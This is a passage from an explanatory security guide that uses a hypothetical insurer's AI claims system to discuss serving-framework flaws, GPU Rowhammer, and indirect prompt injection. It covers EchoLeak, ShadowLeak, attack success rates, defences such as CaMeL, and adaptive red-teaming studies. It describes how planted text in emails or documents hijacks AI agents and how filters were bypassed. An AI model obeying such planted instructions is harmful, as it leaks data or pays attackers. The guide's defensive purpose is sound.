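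Other developers had copied the code. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces the same mistake through widely used serving programs, in some cases copied line for line. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ* names NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang and Modular Max. The affected file in SGLang was marked "Adapted from vLLM". The Hacker News (2025) also lists Microsoft among the companies with affected software.

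Meta repaired its framework by replacing pickle with a format based on JSON, a plain-text way of writing data. The copies remained vulnerable until their own developers found and fixed the problem. An inventory of installed packages might not have revealed them, because code pasted into another program does not appear as a separate package. There seems to be no published count of servers that attackers took over this way, so ShadowMQ is stronger evidence that servers were vulnerable than that attackers harmed them.

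The serving programs lacked two requirements: a process should accept messages only from senders it can identify, and reading a message should never run code. Either would have prevented most of the danger, but the insurer needs both because an intruder may steal a legitimate sender's identity.

### Ray and the missing login

Ray is a free framework that spreads AI work across a group of machines. Developers submit jobs through an interface, and Ray runs whatever code the jobs contain. For years Ray had no login of its own. *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes this as a flaw that lets a remote attacker run arbitrary code, but marks it "Disputed". The flaw's severity score was 9.8 out of 10. TechTarget reported in 2024 that Anyscale, the company behind Ray, fixed four other flaws but called this one a feature.

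Criminals were already using it. Oligo described a first wave of attacks, which it named ShadowRay, in March 2024. In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a second wave by a different group. These attackers mostly used the stolen machines to mine cryptocurrency, and they used only about 60% of the computing power so the owners would not notice. They also searched for keys to the owners' cloud accounts, and one remote connection stayed open for 22 hours.

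Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at "more than 230,000" in one place and "over 200,000" in another, up from a few thousand at the time of the first wave. They confirmed only some of these servers as vulnerable or compromised, and others were decoys, so the figures are not victim counts. Both researchers work for Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks.

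Nobody seems to have reported that the attackers corrupted a model. Mining was probably an easier way to make money. Lumelsky and Elbaz give a rental price of $3–4 an hour for one type of GPU, so at that price 60% of an eight-GPU cluster is worth about $350–460 a day. But an attacker who can run any code on a cluster can usually also replace a model stored there, if the cluster has permission to change it.

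Anyscale's case is reasonable because running submitted code is Ray's purpose, and Ray's documentation said that "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." An owner who followed this advice was not open to attack from the internet. In eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*, Neil Carpenter of the security company Orca replies that Ray could at least have blocked connections from outside the immediate network by default.

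Carpenter has the better argument about the default. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, an owner who forgot to configure Ray would get an error message, whereas with open access everything appears to work. Anyscale's account has since moved closer to Carpenter's view. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, on the company's site, Saglam (2025) writes that the old arrangement was enough for trusted environments but "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments".

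In version 2.52.0, Anyscale added an optional login that checks for a secret token. The company VulnCheck then filed a second vulnerability record because the login was off by default. VulnCheck withdrew the record six days later, partly because the setting did not count as a flaw under Anyscale's own security model. NVD now lists the record as rejected. According to the withdrawn record, Anyscale planned to turn the login on by default in a later release.

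Requiring a login would not by itself make an exposed Ray system safe. Ray's newer documentation says that tokens supplement network controls rather than replace them. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed a different Ray flaw as under active attack, and The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that federal agencies had three days to fix it. An organisation can act that fast only if it knows where it runs Ray.

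### How trusted networks stop being trusted

The ShadowMQ programs and Ray have a similar weakness. Their developers relied on network access to determine which requests to accept, assuming that anyone able to send a message could be trusted.

Suppose a data scientist at the insurer runs Ray on an office machine that only the team can reach. Later, the team moves the work to rented servers and opens Ray's control page to the internet so that staff can check jobs from home. The office firewall was the only thing keeping strangers out, and the new servers are not behind it. Functional tests still pass because the software is the same and every job still runs.

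Even a network that stays closed is less trustworthy than it looks, because an intruder needs only one machine inside it. If the office has 200 laptops and criminals have a 1% chance of taking over each one in a year, independently of the others, the chance that they get at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Each component should therefore check who is sending a request, even when the request comes from inside. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation.

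### Memory errors on shared hardware

Cloud companies sometimes let several customers take turns on one GPU. The GPU's memory stores each bit as an electric charge, and rapid, repeated access to one row can disturb the charge in nearby rows until some bits flip, a fault called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) first demonstrated it on a graphics card separate from the CPU, an NVIDIA A6000. The attacker ran ordinary programs on the same GPU as the victim, without special permissions.

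They produced only eight bit flips in the parts of memory they tested, but one was enough to ruin a model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number whose size is usually

2^(E − 15) × (1 + m/1024),

where five of the bits give E and ten give m. The largest bit of E is worth 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶ = 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and swamps the others in the calculation.

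With the most damaging flip, the average accuracy of five image models fell from 71% to below 0.1%. Flips in the m part of a weight had almost no effect. The researchers made 50 attempts on each model, which took about 30 minutes, and reported the worst result. On average, eight attempts were enough to cut a model's accuracy by 99%.

The missing requirement is that one customer's programs must not be able to change another customer's memory. The first fix was error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits so the hardware can correct one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. In the GPUHammer tests, turning ECC on slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10% and took up 6.5% of the memory. When they wrote *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default. The slowdown and lost memory may explain that choice.

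ECC alone is no longer enough on this GPU. In September, some of the same researchers published a stronger attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) and tested it on four NVIDIA workstation GPU models. With ECC off, they counted about 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the GPUHammer study.

With ECC on, the A6000 had 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one that it wrongly "corrected" without warning. The 94 errors occurred about once an hour on average, and each made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The researchers also gained full control of the host computer with ECC on. They saw no bit flips on the other memory types and newer GPUs they tested, although a different attack might work on those.

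According to OSG (2026), which supports shared scientific computing, NVIDIA now advises customers to combine ECC with settings that restrict which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach, to monitor memory errors, and to review how they share GPUs. A driver update alone does not solve the problem. EGI SVG (2026), a security group for European research computing, advises against sharing a GPU between customers. A customer with a whole GPU is safe from neighbours on that chip, but a malicious program among the customer's own jobs could still attack the host.

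### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only model files | Code that runs when someone opens a model | Converting older models | Backdoors in the weights |
| Authentication by default | Use of an interface by strangers | Issuing and renewing keys | Stolen keys; flaws in the software |
| Separate training and serving | Changes to the running model by a training job | Extra machines; slower releases | A corrupted model that staff approve |
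| Least privilege | Spread from one component to others | Staff time; work that stops for lack of permission | Misuse of permissions the task needs |
| Isolation between customers | Tampering by others on the same hardware | Paying for unused capacity | The provider's own staff |
| Error-correcting memory | Single flipped bits | 3–10% of speed; 6.5% of memory | Several flips in one block |

Only the ECC overheads in this table come from measurements. They matter little to the insurer, which handles 2,000 claims a day and can probably accept a 10% loss of speed. Isolation may be a greater burden, because if the insurer's models need only a quarter of a GPU, a whole one could cost up to four times as much as a shared one.

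Separate training and serving environments are worth the money because developers constantly have to run new code on the training machines, while the serving machines only need to load an approved model and answer requests. Ray does not isolate jobs within a cluster, so if the insurer used one cluster for both, a faulty or malicious training job might reach the model that decides claims. With two clusters, only the approved model file needs to pass between them.

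Least privilege limits the damage when another safeguard fails. The serving program should be able to read the approved model and its instructions but not change them, and it needs no key to the insurer's cloud account. An attacker who breaks into the program and searches for keys, as the ShadowRay attackers did, then finds none that open the company's other systems.

The incidents Grosse and colleagues collected suggest that ordinary good practice was neglected. Authentication and least privilege are good examples of such practice, and the insurer should put them in place before spending money on defenses against rarer threats such as Rowhammer.

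### A platform requirement for the insurer

The hash check from the earlier model requirement stops an unapproved file from loading. The insurer also has to protect the machine while the approved model is running:

An intruder might control an office laptop, a training account or a server rented from the same provider. Without an administrator's or approver's credentials, the intruder must not be able to run code on the machines that decide claims, or change the model, its instructions or its decisions. Before each release and after every network change, testers who did not build the platform try to connect to every interface from each of the three positions. They attempt each forbidden action through any interface that responds, and the release goes ahead only if every attempt fails.

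The testers should find the interfaces by scanning the machines, because the design documents may not list a control page that someone opened for convenience. If they find 12 interfaces, trying each from three starting positions makes 36 connections. A script can try them all in minutes, so the insurer can also run it every night to catch any port opened between releases. The forbidden actions take longer to test, but few interfaces should respond to an intruder.

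This test does not cover memory errors. Few insurers could mount a Rowhammer attack on their own hardware, and a failed attempt would prove little. The testers should confirm that ECC and the host's memory protection are on and that no other customer uses the GPU. The provider may have to supply evidence that the GPU is not shared.

The requirement also doesn't cover the provider's administrators, who normally have enough access to change anything on the machines. The insurer could pay for confidential computing, a hardware feature designed to prevent even the provider from accessing a customer's data in memory. It could also run the claims system on its own servers, but its own administrators would then have the same access. If it does neither, it should record the risk from the provider's administrators in its risk register.

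## Limiting what a model's output can set off in other systems

An approved model on a well-protected server can still give a wrong answer, but the insurer loses money only when another program or a person acts on that answer. Harm can spread to other systems in two ways. A program may treat the model's output as trusted code, a command or a fact. Alternatively, the model may have permissions, such as the ability to send email, and an attacker may steer it through the material it reads.

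### Programs that trust what a model writes

Suppose the insurer's model writes a short note on each claim, and staff read the notes in a web browser. If the website inserts the notes into the page as code, any script in a note will run in the employee's browser with the employee's permissions. A program that runs database queries exactly as a model wrote them has the same weakness.

A model's output needs the same treatment as text from a stranger, because a stranger may have influenced it. Web developers already display such text as plain text and put it into fixed queries with blanks for the values, so that the database never interprets a value as a command.

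Facts in a model's output are easier to overlook because they don't look like code. If the payment program takes the account number from the model's output, one changed digit sends the money to someone else, whether an attacker caused the change or the model misread a scan. The program should look up the account in the policy record instead. It should also reject any automatic payment above £1,000 and any decision other than "pay" or "refer to staff". These checks are easy to implement and work whatever caused the bad output.

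### The confused deputy

The danger from a model with its own permissions resembles an older problem called the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler could write to a system folder that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user who wasn't allowed to change those records specified the billing file as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it.

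Indirect prompt injection exploits a language model's authority in a similar way. An attacker places instructions where the model will later find them, for instance on a web page or in an email. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of this attack. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper sorts the possible harm into information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability.

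Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on test applications built on GPT-4 and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open, including text the user could not see. The demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed. Greshake and colleagues also noted that an attacker might only need to state a goal, because the model could work out the details, which would let people with little technical skill carry out the attack.

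The best-known product case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the attacker needed no account and only had to send an email to an employee who used Copilot. When the employee later asked a question that led Copilot to read the email, confidential material the employee had access to could leave the company without the employee clicking a link. The Aim Security researchers who found the flaw got past Copilot's filter for planted instructions and both of its controls on outgoing links and content.

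Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from a production system. However, only the researchers are known to have carried out the attack, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

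A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user connected it to Gmail. The stolen data would have left from ChatGPT's servers, so a victim's employer might have found no trace of the theft in its own logs. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed by early August.

Both cases were breaches of confidentiality, but they resulted from a failure of integrity, because an outsider decided what the assistant did. If Copilot had been able to make payments, the same kind of failure could have cost money. The insurer's model carries this risk because claimants write much of what it reads.

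### How often attacks succeed now

The most recent figures come from a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), and from the developers' own tests, reported by VentureBeat, The Decoder and Cross (*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026).

| Model and date | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
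| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| 13 leading models, March 2026 | Public competition with 464 participants | 0.5–8.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Test by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 2.87% |

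The rows differ in their attackers, tasks and counting methods, so they are not a ranking. The competition is the most realistic test in one respect, because hundreds of people could change their approach after each failure. They made 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Every model failed at least some of the time, and some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on several model families.

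Newer models are harder for attackers to steer. On Gray Swan's test, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A result of zero in 129 independent browser scenarios is still consistent with a true rate of about 2.3%, by the same calculation as for the insurer's 300 invalid claims.

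Persistence also helped attackers against Opus 4.6. On the graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The second rate would have been almost 100% if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, so some targets probably resisted however often the attackers tried. A claimant who finds one of the weaker targets can keep using it.

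If the insurer's system did as well as GPT-6 Sol did in OpenAI's test and received 100 malicious claims a day for £1,000 each, it would lose an average of £2,870 a day, or more than £1 million a year. That 2.87% rate would also exceed the insurer's own limit of 1%. The real rate could be higher or lower, because none of these tests used the insurer's documents. But Gray Swan's recurring competition does cover this kind of harm, since its scenarios include unintended financial transactions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

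### Training and filters

Developers have mostly lowered these rates by training models to prioritize the developer's instructions over anything in a document, marking which parts of the input are data, and adding filters for planted instructions.

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that such measures cannot make up for the lack of separation between instructions and data. Prompt injection may therefore never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be, and an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to avoid using a language model for the task. David C also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases.

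This argument allows for attacks becoming rare, so the lower success rates do not refute it. How rare they need to be depends on what the output can do. A 2% success rate may be tolerable in an assistant that only summarises web pages for its user, but it is expensive in a system that pays strangers.

Training a model to resist injection can also appear more effective on a familiar test than on a new one. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way. Attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks with planted instructions, and 9.0% of the time on harder, less predictable tasks. The share of tasks the model completed also fell, from about 80% to 53.4%.

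An attacker can get around a filter that blocks one suspicious phrase by rewording the instruction, and EchoLeak got past a filter that Microsoft had built to block such instructions. Defences that only add warnings or markers to the model's input seem to be even weaker. In the tests reported in *Kairos* (2026), they left the agents about as useful as before but lowered the attack success rate by at most 10.2 percentage points.

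These measures are still worth having, because many of them cost little and every attack they block saves money. But they cannot meet a requirement that a harmful action never happens.

### CaMeL

Google and ETH Zurich researchers tried to provide such a guarantee without changing the model. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". It works as follows:

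1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside material, and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line.
3. When a line needs information from an outside document, a second model reads the document and returns the information in a fixed format. This model cannot use any tools.
4. The software labels each value with its source and with who may receive it.
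5. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a written policy and either allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

Suppose a manager at the insurer asks the system to email a summary of a claim to the employee handling it. The program finds the claim, has the second model summarise it, and sends the summary to an address from the staff list. An instruction hidden in the claim can still make the summary false, but it cannot add another recipient, because the program was finished before any model read the claim.

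CaMeL's main drawback is that it leaves tasks unfinished. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo. Debenedetti and colleagues later revised their result to 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Other researchers have reported much lower completion rates. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Kairos* also reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks, while an agent without defences completed 87.0% in one of the paper's set-ups.

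Both reruns come from papers that present a competing defence, so the researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully. But there are also technical explanations. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's answer before seeing one, so someone must document the format of every answer in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found this necessary for reasonable results and describes it as a modest, one-time job.

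A defense's test results also depend on the model it runs with. *MetaPermit* (2026) ran CaMeL with a model that often wrote incomplete programs. In 5,581 attack cases, both the attack and the user's task failed, and in 4,706 of those the system took at most two actions before it stopped. An agent that does almost nothing is safe from most attacks, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence of security without the task completion rate.

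The policy checks in step 5 account for part of the loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with and without these checks, and some attacks succeeded without them. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the system completed far fewer tasks.

CaMeL also doesn't defend against dishonest user requests, and it can leak information indirectly, for instance through the number of times a program repeats a step. The most important gap for the insurer arises when a user asks an agent to make a payment described in a document. If an attacker wrote the document, the agent pays the attacker while doing what the user asked. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independent systems ran into the same few cases, and treats these cases as a limit of any defence that tracks where information came from.

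Claims handling consists largely of such payments. A design like CaMeL could stop a claimant's document from making the system email someone's medical history, but it could not verify that an invoice is genuine.

### Design patterns that trade usefulness for guarantees

CaMeL was meant for general assistants. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that agents able to do anything are unlikely to become reliably safe with current models, and that designers should restrict what each agent can do. Once an agent has read untrusted material, it should be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". They describe six ways to approach this:

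| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The agent cannot react to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside material | Planted text can still change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can still get itself wrongly classified |
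| Dual model | One model uses tools but never reads outside text; another reads it but has no tools | The first model has to plan without seeing the content |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | False content can still pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The reply may miss details of the request |

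The guarantees come from ordinary software, so they hold even if an attacker fully controls what the model writes after reading a document. They cover only the actions the pattern rules out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten example applications, including a CV screener and a customer-service chatbot, but they do not measure how many tasks each design would no longer be able to perform.

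Map-reduce suits the insurer best. A model could read each document separately and return only an amount, a date and a yes or no on whether the document supports the claim. Ordinary code would compare the answers with the policy and decide. Hidden text in an invoice might get that claim approved, as a well-forged invoice could anyway, but it could not affect anyone else's claim. The design would miss connections between documents, such as two photographs that show different cars, unless the insurer wrote a separate check for them.

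David C recommends a simpler rule, proposed in a discussion on social media, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose material it is processing. The Record reports that the person who proposed the rule admitted it would "massively limit" what agents can do. In the insurer's case, a claimant may submit a claim but not approve one, so a model that has read a claimant's documents could no longer approve payments, and the automatic service would end.

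The insurer could reasonably decide that quick payments are worth accepting some fraud. It would then be breaking the rule knowingly and would need another way to limit the loss.

### A ceiling on payments

Capping automatic payments at £200,000 a day cuts the insurer's worst-case daily loss from £2 million to £200,000. The normal daily total is £150,000, so on most days the cap would not affect payments.

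A ceiling of £50,000 would reduce the worst loss further, but it would hold up £100,000 of normal payments every day, or two thirds of their value. At an average of £300 per payment, about 333 customers a day would have to wait for staff. The insurer might accept this for a few days during an attack, but a permanent ceiling this low would defeat the purpose of the system.

The ceiling has to be set in the payment program, under credentials that the model cannot use. If the insurer only wrote "never pay more than £200,000 a day" in the model's instructions, an attacker who could manipulate the model could also make it ignore that instruction. The program should count payments over the previous 24 hours instead of resetting at midnight. Otherwise an attacker could take £200,000 just before midnight and another £200,000 just after.

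A storm could push honest claims above the ceiling, so claims beyond it should go to staff instead of being refused, and two managers acting together should be able to raise it for a day. An attacker can also use up the ceiling early with 200 false claims, so that honest customers have to wait. That does less damage than a £2 million loss, but the insurer needs enough staff to review the claims passed to them.

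Slow fraud stays below the ceiling. Ten false claims a day bring the total to only £160,000, and in principle an attacker could take up to £50,000 on every normal day without reaching the ceiling. Smaller limits, such as two automatic payments per policy per year, help. An attacker who wanted £50,000 a day would then need 25 new policies every day, which would cost money and attract attention.

The model's other permissions should be limited in the same way. If the model has to ask claimants for missing documents, the insurer can let it choose from a few fixed messages that go only to the address in the policy record. The model then cannot send a medical report to a stranger, whatever it reads.

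### When human approval works

Many designers require a person to approve the model's actions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends mandatory approval for payments, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. Approval can stop an attack that has got past every other defense, but only if the person actually evaluates the request.

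Someone reviewing a payment proposed by a model needs to see the payment itself, with the recipient and amount shown directly from the payment program. The model's summary is not enough, because an attacker who steered the model may also have shaped the summary. The reviewer also needs the original documents, time to read them, and a manager who tolerates some delay.

People who see the same request all day tend to approve it out of habit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, though they cite no measurements. Akhawe and Felt measured similar behavior in a 2013 field study of more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a third of Firefox's. Firefox could remember a user's earlier decision and so showed fewer repeat warnings, which may explain part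 of the difference. Many of the people who clicked through were probably right to do so, since such warnings are often false alarms, but repeatedly dismissing false alarms also makes clicking through a habit.

The insurer would create the same conditions if it had staff approve all 500 automatic payments a day. At two minutes each, the reviews would take about 17 hours. If one claim in 100 were false, a reviewer who approved everything would be right 99% of the time and would rarely see any sign of a mistake.

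The usual answer is to require approval only for rare, high-stakes actions. Tallam and Miller propose three tiers: harmless reading goes ahead after a basic check, changes within the user's own files need a quick confirmation if they involve untrusted data, and irreversible actions such as bank transfers need full approval. They do not test this design on CaMeL, but it is sensible because it focuses people's attention on the actions where a mistake would do the most harm.

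For the insurer, though, payments are irreversible and routine, so it can't just follow advice to have a person approve each one. It could rely on the ceiling for small payments and require a person's approval for changes to a customer's bank account, claims above £1,000 and any increase in the ceiling. If that came to 20 requests a day, a reviewer could spend 15 minutes on each and finish in five hours.

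The insurer can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding a few false requests each week. If the reviewers approve most of these, the insurer should send them fewer requests or allow more time for each, and until then it should not count their approval as a safeguard.

### A requirement that assumes the model has failed

The insurer's earlier requirement on manipulated claims limits how often a claimant can fool the model. It also needs one that holds when the claimant succeeds every time:

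A claimant who controls everything the model writes must not be able to make the system pay out more than £200,000 automatically in any 24 hours, pay an account that is not in the policy record, or message anyone except the policyholder. Before each release, testers copy the system and replace the model with a program that approves every claim at £1,000 and requests each forbidden action. They submit 2,000 claims over a simulated 24 hours that run past midnight, then submit 2,000 at once to a fresh copy. The release goes ahead only if neither copy pays more than 200 claims or carries out a forbidden action.

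Testers who replace the model don't have to find an attack that works on it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a similar test, in which the researchers inserted the malicious action directly and checked whether limits outside the model would stop it. In a separate test of ordinary use, those limits lowered the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points. The insurer's ceiling should lower task completion by less, since a normal day's payments fit under it.

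The run with simultaneous claims tests for an ordinary programming mistake. If the system checks the daily total for two payments before adding either one to it, both can go through when only one should. With 2,000 claims arriving together, this mistake could let the system pay far more than £200,000, even though the ceiling works when claims arrive one at a time.

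## Testing before release, and detecting and undoing corruption afterwards

The insurer now has six security requirements, each with a test that can block a release. Before testing starts, it should write down the terms of every test, including the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the pass mark. If the system approves four of the 300 invalid claims a few days before a planned launch, someone will probably suggest that two of the four attacks were unrealistic, or that 2% was a reasonable limit all along. Because the terms are already written down, anyone who wants to change them has to do so openly.

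### Running a fair test

The independent testers that ETSI recommends should have skills that suit the system. Developers tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they designed the defences, and an outsider is more likely to try others. The testers should still know how the defences work, because a real attacker may find out from an employee or a supplier, or by running many small experiments.

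Testers should attack a copy of the whole claims system, with the same document reader, filters, model, instructions and payment program as the live one. A published score for the model alone doesn't show how the other parts change the result of an attack. A model that ignores a planted instruction in plain text might follow it when the document reader extracts the same words from a scanned invoice. The payment program might also prevent harm by rejecting a decision that the planted instruction has corrupted.

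ETSI also recommends treating a major update as a new version and testing it again. It does not define "major", and small changes can matter, as when the insurer let its model send emails. A table agreed in advance saves arguing about each change:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New, retrained or quantised model | Manipulated claims; photographs; unapproved files |
| New instructions or filters | Manipulated claims; photographs |
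| New source of training data | Selection of training data, then the tests for a retrained model |
| New permission or higher payment limit | Manipulated claims; payments with the model replaced |
| New server or network setting | Connections from an intruder's positions; unapproved files |
| No change for six months | Manipulated claims and photographs, using attacks published since |

### Why testers must adapt to the defence

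Research on image classifiers showed that a defence can pass its designers' tests and still be weak. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke published defences that had only made the model's gradient useless to an attacker. The inputs that fooled the model still existed, and an attacker could find them another way. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke another group of published defences.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did the same for language models. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's restrictions). The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

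The attacks used existing ideas. Software proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition. Against two defences that mark or repeat the trusted part of the input, a standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 2% to 96% against Meta SecAlign, the model that did fairly well in *AgentDyn*. Adapted attacks beat three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

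These figures count attacks that worked after a search, so they cannot be compared with success rates for single attempts. The automated attack on the filters also used their confidence scores, which the insurer would hide. But the tests show that a buyer can learn little about a defence by testing it against a fixed list of known attacks.

On a selected set of scenarios, the human participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The insurer should therefore pay for skilled testers as well as a testing program. Nasr and colleagues also found that models used to grade attacks can be unreliable, so they checked the attacks by hand. The insurer can check the test copy's payment records instead.

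*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, reports how much more often attacks succeeded when they were developed for a specific model. Against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time, on tasks the testers had not used to develop them.

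Newer models resist such attacks better, but the choice of test attacks still matters. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in the public competition with 13 leading models, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. Testers can therefore start with attacks that have beaten the most robust models and adapt them to the insurer's system.

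A defence that an expert can beat may still be worth having, because many fraudsters are not experts and their time costs money. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop some unsophisticated attacks, but they did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Suppose a filter raises the cost of finding a document that fools the claims system from £50 to £2,000. If each successful claim pays £1,000, a fraudster who can use the document only once loses money, but one who can use it ten times still makes £8,000. The filter therefore deters fraud much better if the insurer also limits repeated claims. The testers should record how many hours and attempts each success took, so that the insurer can estimate how much cost the filter adds.

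### What a pass shows

If none of the insurer's 300 attempts succeeds, the true success rate for the kinds of attack in the test is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For any number n of independent attempts without a success, the upper limit p comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts.

Variations on one idea count for less than separate ideas. If the testers write ten versions of each of 30 ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts count as only 30, and the upper limit is about 10%.

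Repeating the test until the system passes also weakens the result. If the true rate is 1% and the developers improve nothing, the chance of passing at least once in ten tries is still 1 − 0.951¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. The insurer should record every run and ask what changed after each failure.

The test can also fail a good system. A system with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, would still fail about 26% of the time, because 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26. The insurer could allow one successful attack, but would then need 473 attempts for the same confidence. It would have to choose that version before seeing any results.

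Even a low success rate helps an attacker who can keep trying. At 1% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. Real attempts may not be independent, as the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested. When CAISI tried five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts, far less than independent attempts would have produced.

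An average can also hide the worst outcome. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files, and CAISI recommends looking at each task separately. The insurer should likewise look at a £50 overpayment separately from a payment to a stranger's account. Its testers should also send some documents repeatedly, because a model can refuse a document once and accept it the next time.

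### What to watch in operation

Testing before release covers only attacks that someone thought to try, so the insurer has to keep monitoring the live system. For every claim, the insurer should log the documents, the versions of the model and its instructions, anything the system looked up, the model's answer and the action that followed. ETSI also recommends logging changes to instructions and other settings.

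The serving program should be able to add to the logs but not edit them, or an intruder could remove the evidence. The logs will contain medical reports, so the insurer also has to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them. Early deletion protects customers' privacy but may leave investigators without the document that caused a wrong payment.

Ten false claims a day at £1,000 each are hard to see in the insurer's daily total. But if five payments exceed £950 on a normal day, the fraud triples that number to 15. A fraudster who expects this check may claim £600 instead, so the insurer should also watch for other patterns, such as a sudden rise in invoices from one garage.

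Staff can check whether payments were correct by reviewing a random sample. If ten of 510 automatic payments are false, a sample of 20 has about a 33% chance of including at least one. Repeating this over five working days raises the chance to about 86%. The reviewers need evidence that the model did not have, perhaps from a call to the garage, or the same forged invoice may fool them too.

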